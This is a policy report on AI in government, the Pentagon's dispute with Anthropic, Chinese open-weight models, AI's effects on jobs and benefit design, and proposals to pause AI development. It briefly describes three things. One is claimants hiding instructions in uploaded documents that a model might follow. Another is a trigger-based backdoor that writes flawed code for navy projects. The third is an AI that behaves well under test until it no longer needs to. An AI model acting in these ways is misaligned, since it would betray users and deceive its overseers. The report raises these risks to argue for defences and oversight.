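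Both figures are the users' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Britain's Department for Business and Trade also observed staff doing set tasks in its three-month trial of 1,000 Copilot licences. Copilot users wrote summaries and emails slightly faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides faster but worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. Today's models are much better at spreadsheets, so the individual results are out of date, but the distinction between saving time and getting more done still matters.

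An assistant does not have to save much time to be worth buying. At Copilot's list price of $30 a month, and for an employee who costs $50 an hour:

- yearly cost: 12 × $30 = $360
- time needed to cover it: 360 ÷ 50 = 7.2 hours a year
- over 220 working days: about 2 minutes a day

The licence would pay for itself even if the British civil servants had overestimated the time they saved tenfold, provided they used that time well. None of these trials measured whether the public got faster decisions, the benefit Anthropic promises in its examples.

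Auditors have found that adoption is widespread but limited. When Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023, 37% had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes, and most of the others were testing or planning it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later identified old computer systems and poor data as major obstacles. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many people use each tool.

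### Errors in decisions about benefits

Mistakes matter more when AI helps decide who gets money. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the cases decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. A language model would make different mistakes, because the Michigan system followed fixed rules, but a model could also repeat its mistakes thousands of times before anyone noticed.

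An AI that decides a million claims a year with 99% accuracy gets 10,000 wrong. Caseworkers may well do worse, but their mistakes vary from one caseworker to another. A model is likely to make the same mistake on every similar claim, so that one group of claimants bears most of the harm. Having an official approve each decision helps only if the official has time to think, and one who approves 200 in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

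OMB's 2025 rules require human oversight of high-impact uses of AI and a way to appeal. Two policy institutes had asked for similar protections in their advice on the Action Plan. Just Security reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted standard procedures for challenging decisions made with AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted agencies to publish fuller lists of how they use AI, and it wanted independent oversight of AI in national security.

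Using AI to process benefit claims also creates a security risk, because a claimant could hide instructions in an uploaded document and the model might follow them. Agencies can avoid much of this risk by starting with work that an official can check quickly, such as identifying which document is missing from a claim. Anthropic's examples are mostly about paperwork and delays, so agencies could follow them and still leave the decisions to people.

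### Discounts and dependence

Anthropic would profit if agencies followed its advice, and so would OpenAI, which called the government's use of AI "unacceptably low". An agency should therefore run its own comparison before buying, though the sellers' low prices make it tempting to skip that step. In August 2025 the two companies each offered agencies a year's access for $1. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA expanded its agreement for Claude in October 2026, with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase.

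With no minimum, an agency can formally stop whenever it likes, but an office that has rebuilt its procedures around one model will find it hard to do so. If the 40% discount then ended, the same usage would cost two-thirds more (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67).

A supplier can also prohibit some uses of its AI. This mattered most at the Pentagon, where Claude was the only large language model authorised on classified networks, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

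### The dispute over military uses

Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused.

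Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which would be hard to do by hand. Because this would be legal, a contract that allows any lawful use would allow it.

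The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. In March Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September.

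The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. They also found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

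On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words suggest the law was meant for other kinds of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

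The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in not relying on a supplier that might refuse its terms. It could have protected that interest by buying from another company, and Amodei had offered to keep Claude available while helping it switch. The label went much further, and Reuters reports that Anthropic estimated the lost business at billions of dollars. Other AI companies now have a reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon wants. GSA's discount came a month after the appeals ruling, so the government was promoting Claude to civilian agencies while its largest department was excluding it.

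### Chinese models in federal contract work

Agencies could avoid a supplier's control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The developer could not then change or withdraw the model. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, which makes this option difficult.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, covered only agencies' own purchases and use. Senator Tom Cotton has also asked for a ban that includes contractors.

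A Chinese model can run on an American server without sending any data to China, but its developer may have trained it to act against some users. It might, for instance, write secure code for most customers but leave a flaw whenever a project mentions the navy. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably miss the flaw. Cotton argues in a letter quoted by Semafor that "auditing produces limited assurances".

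The report from the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China compares these models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is easier to replace than a radio mast but harder to find, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. A contractor might therefore break the ban without knowing it. The chairs also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and the ban would be hard to enforce without one.

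In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was only five months older. The committee also describes an attack on South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This evidence, some of the most alarming in the report, supports better defences and perhaps letting defenders study the models closely. It does not support banning contractors from using Chinese models, because hackers could still download them.

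The committees also found that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance that companies want. Until one does, a ban would raise contractors' costs and leave agencies more dependent on a few American companies. The chairs want the government to support an American alternative. If that alternative succeeded, the Pentagon would also have less reason to fear a supplier's restrictions, but the supplier would be unable to stop the Pentagon from using the model for surveillance.

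### Buying now or waiting

An AI assistant that saves a few minutes a day is worth buying whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. The date matters more for how fast agencies should expand their use of AI. Agencies can wait for trials that measure queues and error rates if the expert panel's later forecast is right, and prices may fall in the meantime. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, a two-year trial would end after the models it tested had become obsolete, so agencies would have to learn by using AI in work where mistakes are easy to reverse.

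If human-level AI arrives early, it also becomes more urgent to set terms for how agencies use it. Mass surveillance has always needed many people, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. AI that could do nearly all remote work would remove most of that obstacle. By changing the law on buying Americans' data, Congress could settle whether agencies may use any supplier's AI for mass surveillance, instead of leaving the decision to whichever company holds the contract.

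## Preparing for job losses

In 2025, Anthropic's only requests to the White House on jobs were for better statistics and a study of the tax base. In June 2026 it published a plan that goes as far as basic income. AI has so far had little visible effect on total US employment, but the clearest sign of trouble is among people starting their careers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

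Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Total employment among young workers fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. The 19% figure is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by 6%.

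The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because young workers left or lost those jobs more often than before. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer.

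The main critics, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. For software engineers and customer-service workers, almost half of it had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations had peaked in spring 2022, as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates.

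They also point out that when a study looks at such a narrow age band, a general hiring freeze can seem to target young workers. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop all hiring for a year but dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter while the older groups stay the same size.

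Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates are a poor explanation for a decline concentrated in entry-level hiring. The August data strengthen this reply because the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also made almost no difference, as young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed either way.

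Education is a bigger problem for the three economists' finding. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 9 when they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. With all their adjustments, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something unrelated to AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting graduates specifically because it can do what they learned. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and the economists say they have not shown that AI caused it.

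The objection about timing seems strong for 2022 and 2023 but weak for the widening since then. AI has probably contributed to the recent part of the decline, though nobody can yet say how much.

### Call centres and the national figures

If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Headcount has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, only 11% of the call-centre workers who change jobs move into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half move to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

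The Philippines is an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure covers information technology and other office services as well as call centres, so both reports may be right.

In the US government's household survey, unemployment among people from the occupations most exposed to AI had barely changed by early 2026 compared with people whose work AI hardly affects, although a difference of less than about one percentage point would be too small to detect. The same survey shows people aged 22 to 25 starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Many of those who fail to get a first job would not count as unemployed, because they go back to college or stop looking.

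The latest overall figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026):

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Participation (share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one) | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| People in work | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |

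Unemployment fell even though slightly fewer people had jobs, because the labour force shrank by a million. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and the extra people in the labour force had all failed to find work, the unemployment rate would be 5.1%. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Average pay therefore bought a little less.

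None of this points specifically to AI. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says net immigration is close to zero, so the United States needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Labor force participation has also hardly changed since January, and if AI's effect were getting worse, it would probably have kept pushing participation down.

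### Why economists' projections differ

Economists disagree far more about AI's future economic effects than about its present ones. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu projected modest growth from higher productivity. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a scenario in which output doubles and wages collapse.

The most important assumption is how much work AI eventually takes over, and in particular whether people keep any tasks that machines can't do more cheaply. If AI affects only a small share of the economy, the gain is roughly that share multiplied by the percentage saved. For example, if AI makes 5% of all work 30% cheaper, the economy gains about 1.5%. Wages don't collapse in this case, because people still do nearly all the other work.

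Wages are harder to predict when AI does most of the work. Suppose a market report takes an analyst ten hours, and AI learns to do nine of them for almost nothing. The analyst can now finish ten reports in the time one used to take. If customers want many more reports at the lower price, the remaining hour of human work becomes valuable and analysts' pay can rise. If customers want the same number as before, nine in ten analysts will need other work, and their competition for those jobs will push down pay there.

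If AI also learns to do the tenth hour of the analyst's work for $2, no employer will pay an analyst more than that for it, however much the economy is producing. If this happens in every occupation, wages fall towards the cost of running the machines while output keeps growing, because a company can add machines much faster than a country can add workers.

What the forecasts imply for wages therefore depends on how they define human-level AI. HLMI, which is cheaper than people at every task, would bring the economy close to the collapse in wages. AGI at the expert panel's cost limit, five times a worker's pay, would replace few accountants until its price fell. Even then, electricians would keep their jobs, though they might have to compete with retrained accountants.

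### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) begins its *Economic Policy Framework* with three things that it wants in any scenario:

- more money for statistical agencies, with a duty on employers and AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how they use AI and what it does to their workforce;
- a small government unit that follows AI through the economy and warns when a policy response is due;
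- modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. In the pandemic, many states took months to pay emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

The other measures depend on how bad things get, with the national unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers; training grants; easier entry to licensed occupations |
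| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments for basic needs; possible limits on how fast firms replace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps including basic income; new taxes, perhaps on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

Anthropic wants the measures in the top row adopted now, since it considers 5% normal for the economy. The investment accounts would build on existing federal accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend these accounts first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations. It would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies, while they can now hold only index funds.

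The accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon, as Anthropic acknowledges. At 7% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $1,400 after five years, slightly more than the $1,310 that the average American private-sector employee earns in a week. By 2050 it would be worth about $5,000. AI companies' shares might grow faster if AI did replace many workers, which is a good reason to include them, but the size of the deposit matters much more.

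At 10% unemployment, the plan relies on extending unemployment insurance. A programme from 1970 already extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests an automatic extension that applies equally in every state. Research on the Great Recession and the pandemic supports this, since longer benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work.

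Anthropic's plan is vaguest about the situation that the company's own forecast makes most relevant. Its recommendations are for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, but Amodei expects powerful AI by mid-2028 if current trends hold. For unemployment above historical peaks, the company lists possible taxes and payments but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

Some measures could also interfere with each other. A tax credit for keeping workers makes sense if a shock is temporary, but if demand for labour has fallen permanently, it pays firms to preserve jobs that will disappear anyway. Anthropic expects to phase out some of these tools in that case, but nobody will know at the time whether the shock is temporary or permanent.

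### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance makes up part of the loss when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Suppose a woman loses a job that paid $60,000 a year and finds one that pays $40,000. A scheme that covered half the difference for two years would pay her $10,000 a year. This gives her a reason to accept the new job sooner, and when she does, the government spends less on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax.

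According to Anthropic's review of the research, Hyman and colleagues (2024) found that wage insurance in the United States raised employment enough to pay for itself. Older studies by Bloom and colleagues (2001) in Canada and Brussig and colleagues (2006) in Germany were less encouraging. The American result may not hold for job losses caused by AI, because the scheme works only if there are other jobs to take. It is also designed for workers who need help for a limited time. If pay in an occupation keeps falling, a two-year supplement runs out while the loss is still growing.

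The evidence on retraining is similarly mixed. Traditional government programmes have had inconsistent results. Shorter courses that prepare people for particular employers or industries have done better, and some have raised participants' incomes significantly. Career counselling and help with job searches have raised earnings modestly, and websites that recommend jobs have modestly improved people's chances of finding work.

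The successful courses place people in jobs that are in strong demand at the time, and this becomes difficult if AI is changing many occupations at once. A nursing course can place a few hundred former call-centre workers more easily than a hundred thousand. Revelio Labs' figures suggest that call-centre workers need such courses, because few reach better-paid jobs on their own, but the figures don't show that the courses would meet that need.

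Paying firms to keep workers has a worse record. It can preserve jobs during a shock, but it can also keep unproductive firms in business, and fraud was widespread in an American pandemic programme of this kind.

### A case the trigger would miss

In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, AI spreads for three years. Some people who lose their jobs find worse ones soon after, while others retire early or stop looking for work. Young people stay in college because they can't find jobs.

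| | Before | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 62.5% | 58% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 5% |
| People in work | 59.4 million | 55.1 million |
| Average pay after inflation | 100 | 85 |
| All workers' pay together | 100 | 79 |

Workers as a group have lost a fifth of their income, but the unemployment rate has not changed, so the measures triggered by 10% unemployment never start. If everyone who left the labour force were still looking for work, the rate would be 11.8%.

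Besides the unemployment rate, Anthropic wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but it sets no threshold for these other measures at which help would begin. Without thresholds, a government could see them all worsen and still argue about whether to act. The United States saw a very mild version of this in the past year, which attracted little attention because the headline unemployment rate was falling.

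Two further triggers would catch most of it: the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which changes little when the population ages, and total pay after inflation. Either could also go off for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ordinary recession, but people who have lost their income need help whatever the cause. The age range would leave out new graduates, so they would need a separate measure.

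The benefits would have to change too. Unemployment insurance mostly helps people who have lost a job and are looking for another, but the best evidence of harm so far concerns young people, many of whom were never hired. Anthropic's proposed payments for basic needs would include newcomers to the job market who can't find work after a documented search, but only once unemployment reached about 10%.

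Any trigger also depends on timely data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, and it collected no household data for October 2025 because of the government shutdown. Payroll records like ADP's are faster and more detailed, which is a good argument for the tracking unit that Anthropic wants.

### Bills in Congress

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews the six bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. They mostly aim to collect better data or support training. Two bills on data are described below, and the other four are the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. It also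 doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if job losses came faster than in past technological changes.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to ESG Dive. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub and track how workers move between jobs. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had a similar rule for layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor", Semafor reported.

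Reports on layoffs would have missed nearly everything that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because the employers in their data hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss more. Employers also have reasons to misreport the cause of layoffs, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting that sales are poor, but worse to the public.

At a Senate hearing on 29 July, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The records would then show which occupations were shrinking, without anyone having to report the reason. She and the other witnesses mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring by skill, warned instead that a company that automates the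 demanding parts of junior jobs may be left without future managers.

None of the six is known to have got further than that hearing. Any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. Democrats are about to take control, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that they would probably propose job incentives and more education and training.

Two newer bills by Democrats go beyond data and training. Senator Ron Wyden's October bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, CBS News reports in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Anthropic proposes something similar for 10% unemployment, and the bill would have the same weakness if people left the labour force, because the jobless rate would not count them. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the AI industry to pay for training and a stronger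 safety net through an "AI Horizon Fund", according to supporters quoted in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Senator Mark Kelly's office, 2026).

Some states are acting before Congress. In August, a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce was awaiting the signature of New York's governor, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

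### Who would pay

Extending unemployment benefits would cost far less than a basic income. If a million people used 26 extra weeks of benefits at $400 a week, that would cost $10.4 billion. A basic income of $1,000 a month for the 276 million Americans aged 16 and over covered by the household survey would cost $3.3 trillion a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was about $100 billion in July, so taxing away all of it would cover only 3% of that cost, and a basic income would need taxes on the whole economy.

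AI could cause tax revenue to grow more slowly than the economy, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose an economy of $100 has $60 of wages taxed at 25% and $40 of capital income taxed at 15%. The government collects $21. If AI raises output to $120 but the share going to wages falls from 60% to 40%, the government collects $22.80. The economy has grown by 20% and tax revenue by about 9%, while many more people need support.

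Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. A capital gains tax would reach everyone who profits from AI, including the owners of firms that use it to employ fewer people. A levy on AI use would be easier to aim at the industry, but companies would probably pass some of it on to customers. It would also tax a hospital that used AI to treat more patients as heavily as a firm that used it to replace staff.

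OpenAI has emphasized ownership more. In June it announced a goal that AI's gains be "widely shared", and Sam Altman discussed with Senator Bernie Sanders a plan for the public to own part of the AI companies through a wealth fund. The fund would pay out whenever the companies did well, so it would need no unemployment trigger. But a 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November, comes to $181 for each of those 276 million people. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each would get about $7 a year. The stakes and the companies would have to be far larger for the payments to replace anyone's wages.

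Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. Alongside Amodei's essay, it committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to fellowships for people early in their careers. Together, these equal about two days of its revenue in late summer. The research money could still be useful, because the evidence for many of the measures above comes from a few studies of much smaller shocks.

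### If AI arrives early or late

Better statistics, working benefit systems and automatic extensions would be useful in an ordinary recession, so the case for them doesn't depend on AI. A state can't rebuild its unemployment system in the months between the first large layoffs and when laid-off workers start missing rent.

Retraining and investment accounts do more good if AGI comes late. A 45-year-old who retrains in 2027 could work in the new occupation until retirement if the expert panel's date of 2050 is right. If AI can do nearly all remote jobs by 2028, a two-year course in another kind of office work might be obsolete before it ends, and training for physical or personal care would be safer. Companies may still adopt AI slowly, which would give workers and governments more time.

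The early arrival of AGI would matter most for long-term income support. Congress would be deciding how to tax and share trillions of dollars while people were already losing their incomes, and the companies that owned the AI would be richer and better able to resist. Congress could instead pass the rules in advance and have them take effect only if employment and total pay fell below set levels. If AGI did not arrive until 2050, the rules would have cost very little.

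## Proposals to slow or pause development

Testing, export controls and income support take time to set up. The AI Futures Project expects AI to advance too fast for these measures to be enough, and wants governments and companies to slow its development.

### Why testing might not be enough

The group's main worry is alignment, which means making an AI reliably do what people intend, even when they can't check its work. In July, Daniel Kokotajlo explained the problem in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An AI smart enough to recognise a test could behave well until it no longer needed to. Developers normally improve a product by finding and fixing its faults, but they might not discover this fault until it was too late.

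Kokotajlo also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to repeat a training run with a different design. Four six-month stops would add two years. But without a slowdown, the group expects only two months between top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*. At that pace, a company that stopped to fix its AI would fall far behind one that didn't.

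Kokotajlo thinks that alignment will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might be too short unless trustworthy AI does much of the research. Nobody knows whether he is right. He cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which is good evidence that developers can't fully control their models, but weaker evidence that faults will stay hidden, because people noticed the break-in.

### Plan A

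The group published its proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a future in which governments follow the group's recommendations, which it calls Plan A. Without them, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. With them, events go as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They declare where their AI chips are and temporarily stop training new models.
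2. Training resumes in the early 2030s, in data centres that both countries can inspect. They set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at TED-AI and use it to work on alignment.
4. In 2040, once they are confident that they have solved alignment, they allow superintelligence. If they haven't solved it, they keep waiting.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that they should share "everything but the model weights", because a secret project could use stolen or published weights to catch up. Customers' conversations would also stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the case for openness as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also help other companies and countries catch up, which the group wants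 because it fears one company or government could otherwise control all the most powerful AI.

The agreement could also break down. By then the world would have many more chips, so a new race would be faster than the one the agreement stopped. The group therefore suggests that America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could threaten to seize the other's data centres, and the country that owned them would destroy the chips rather than lose them.

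Even with this slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, which would be faster growth than at any time in history. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a public dividend supports everyone. The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they did.

### How countries would check compliance

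An agreement on AI would mostly cover chips, because inspectors can count them, which they can't do with ideas. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have enough computing power to matter.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. They could trace the chips through manufacturers' sales records, then visit data centres to count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such visits could start immediately if countries granted access. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits but require new technology.

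Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of what a company might have to prove:

- these chips only run finished models and don't train new ones;
- the model running here is the one that passed the agreed tests;
- this training run uses the agreed code and data.

One simple way to prevent training is to connect the chips with slow cables. *Article VII*, a draft treaty provision on monitoring chips, explains that chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one. This is true of 2025's algorithms but may not remain true. Chips that only run models can also produce practice attempts for reinforcement learning, so inspectors would have to check where the output goes.

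Kokotajlo estimates that the equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, or $50–500 million for a $50 billion data centre. Developing it would take one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario.

The group thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country hid the other 1.5%, better algorithms would gradually make them more useful:

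- improvement needed to match all the country's original chips: 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67 times
- if algorithms become three times as efficient every year: 3.8 years
- if they become 1.5 times as efficient every year: 10.4 years

The group estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to become decisive. This estimate is plausible only if the agreement greatly slows research. Publishing everyone's methods would also help the secret project. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group admits "substantial uncertainty" about such projects.

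### Other calls for a slowdown

Several AI companies and their employees have also asked for a slowdown, or for the means to achieve one. Transformer reports in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option to slow or pause development. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei signed it, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

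Amodei went further on 12 September and called on AI companies to slow down, as Daily Sabah reports in *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). Under his plan, which Huamani describes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), AI companies would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do this. The US government would help companies coordinate, then work with other democracies and finally with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman also supported slower development. Other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

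| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Create an option to slow or pause | Governments and companies |
| Employees' statement, July | Develop tools for setting the pace | The US government, with other countries |
| Plan A, July | Delay superintelligence until 2040 | The United States and China, then other countries |
| Amodei, September | Slow the most advanced development | Companies, then democracies, then authoritarian governments |
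| AI Futures Project, November | Pause the most advanced development, or at least slow it substantially | The whole industry, then governments |

The November call accompanied a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. They did not explain how an industry-wide pause would work.

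Kokotajlo has suggested requiring companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, a measure one country could adopt alone. A company that now spends 60% of its compute on research would have to cut that to 20%, leaving it a third as much for experiments. On Cotra's assumption that research output depends on the square root of compute, its research would slow by about 42%, which would gain some time but fall far short of a pause.

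### Objections to slowing down

Many opponents of a pause fear that China would overtake the United States. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so a seven-month American pause would erase the lead if China kept its pace. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese developers mostly build on American progress and would slow down too. This reply is convincing for a short pause, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, but less so for a long one, because China could use the time to develop its own methods. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

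China's weaker position also gives it a reason to accept Plan A, which would bring it nearly level with the United States. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and the group expects the leading American companies to oppose the deal strongly.

A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits, such as new medicines. Supporters of Plan A answer that the 2030s would still bring rapid growth and cures for many diseases under the plan, but that is true only if AI becomes as powerful as they expect. Astral Codex Ten also accepts that a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, including pandemics and nuclear war.

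Experience with arms control suggests that an AI agreement might not last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an AI agreement could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War treaties.

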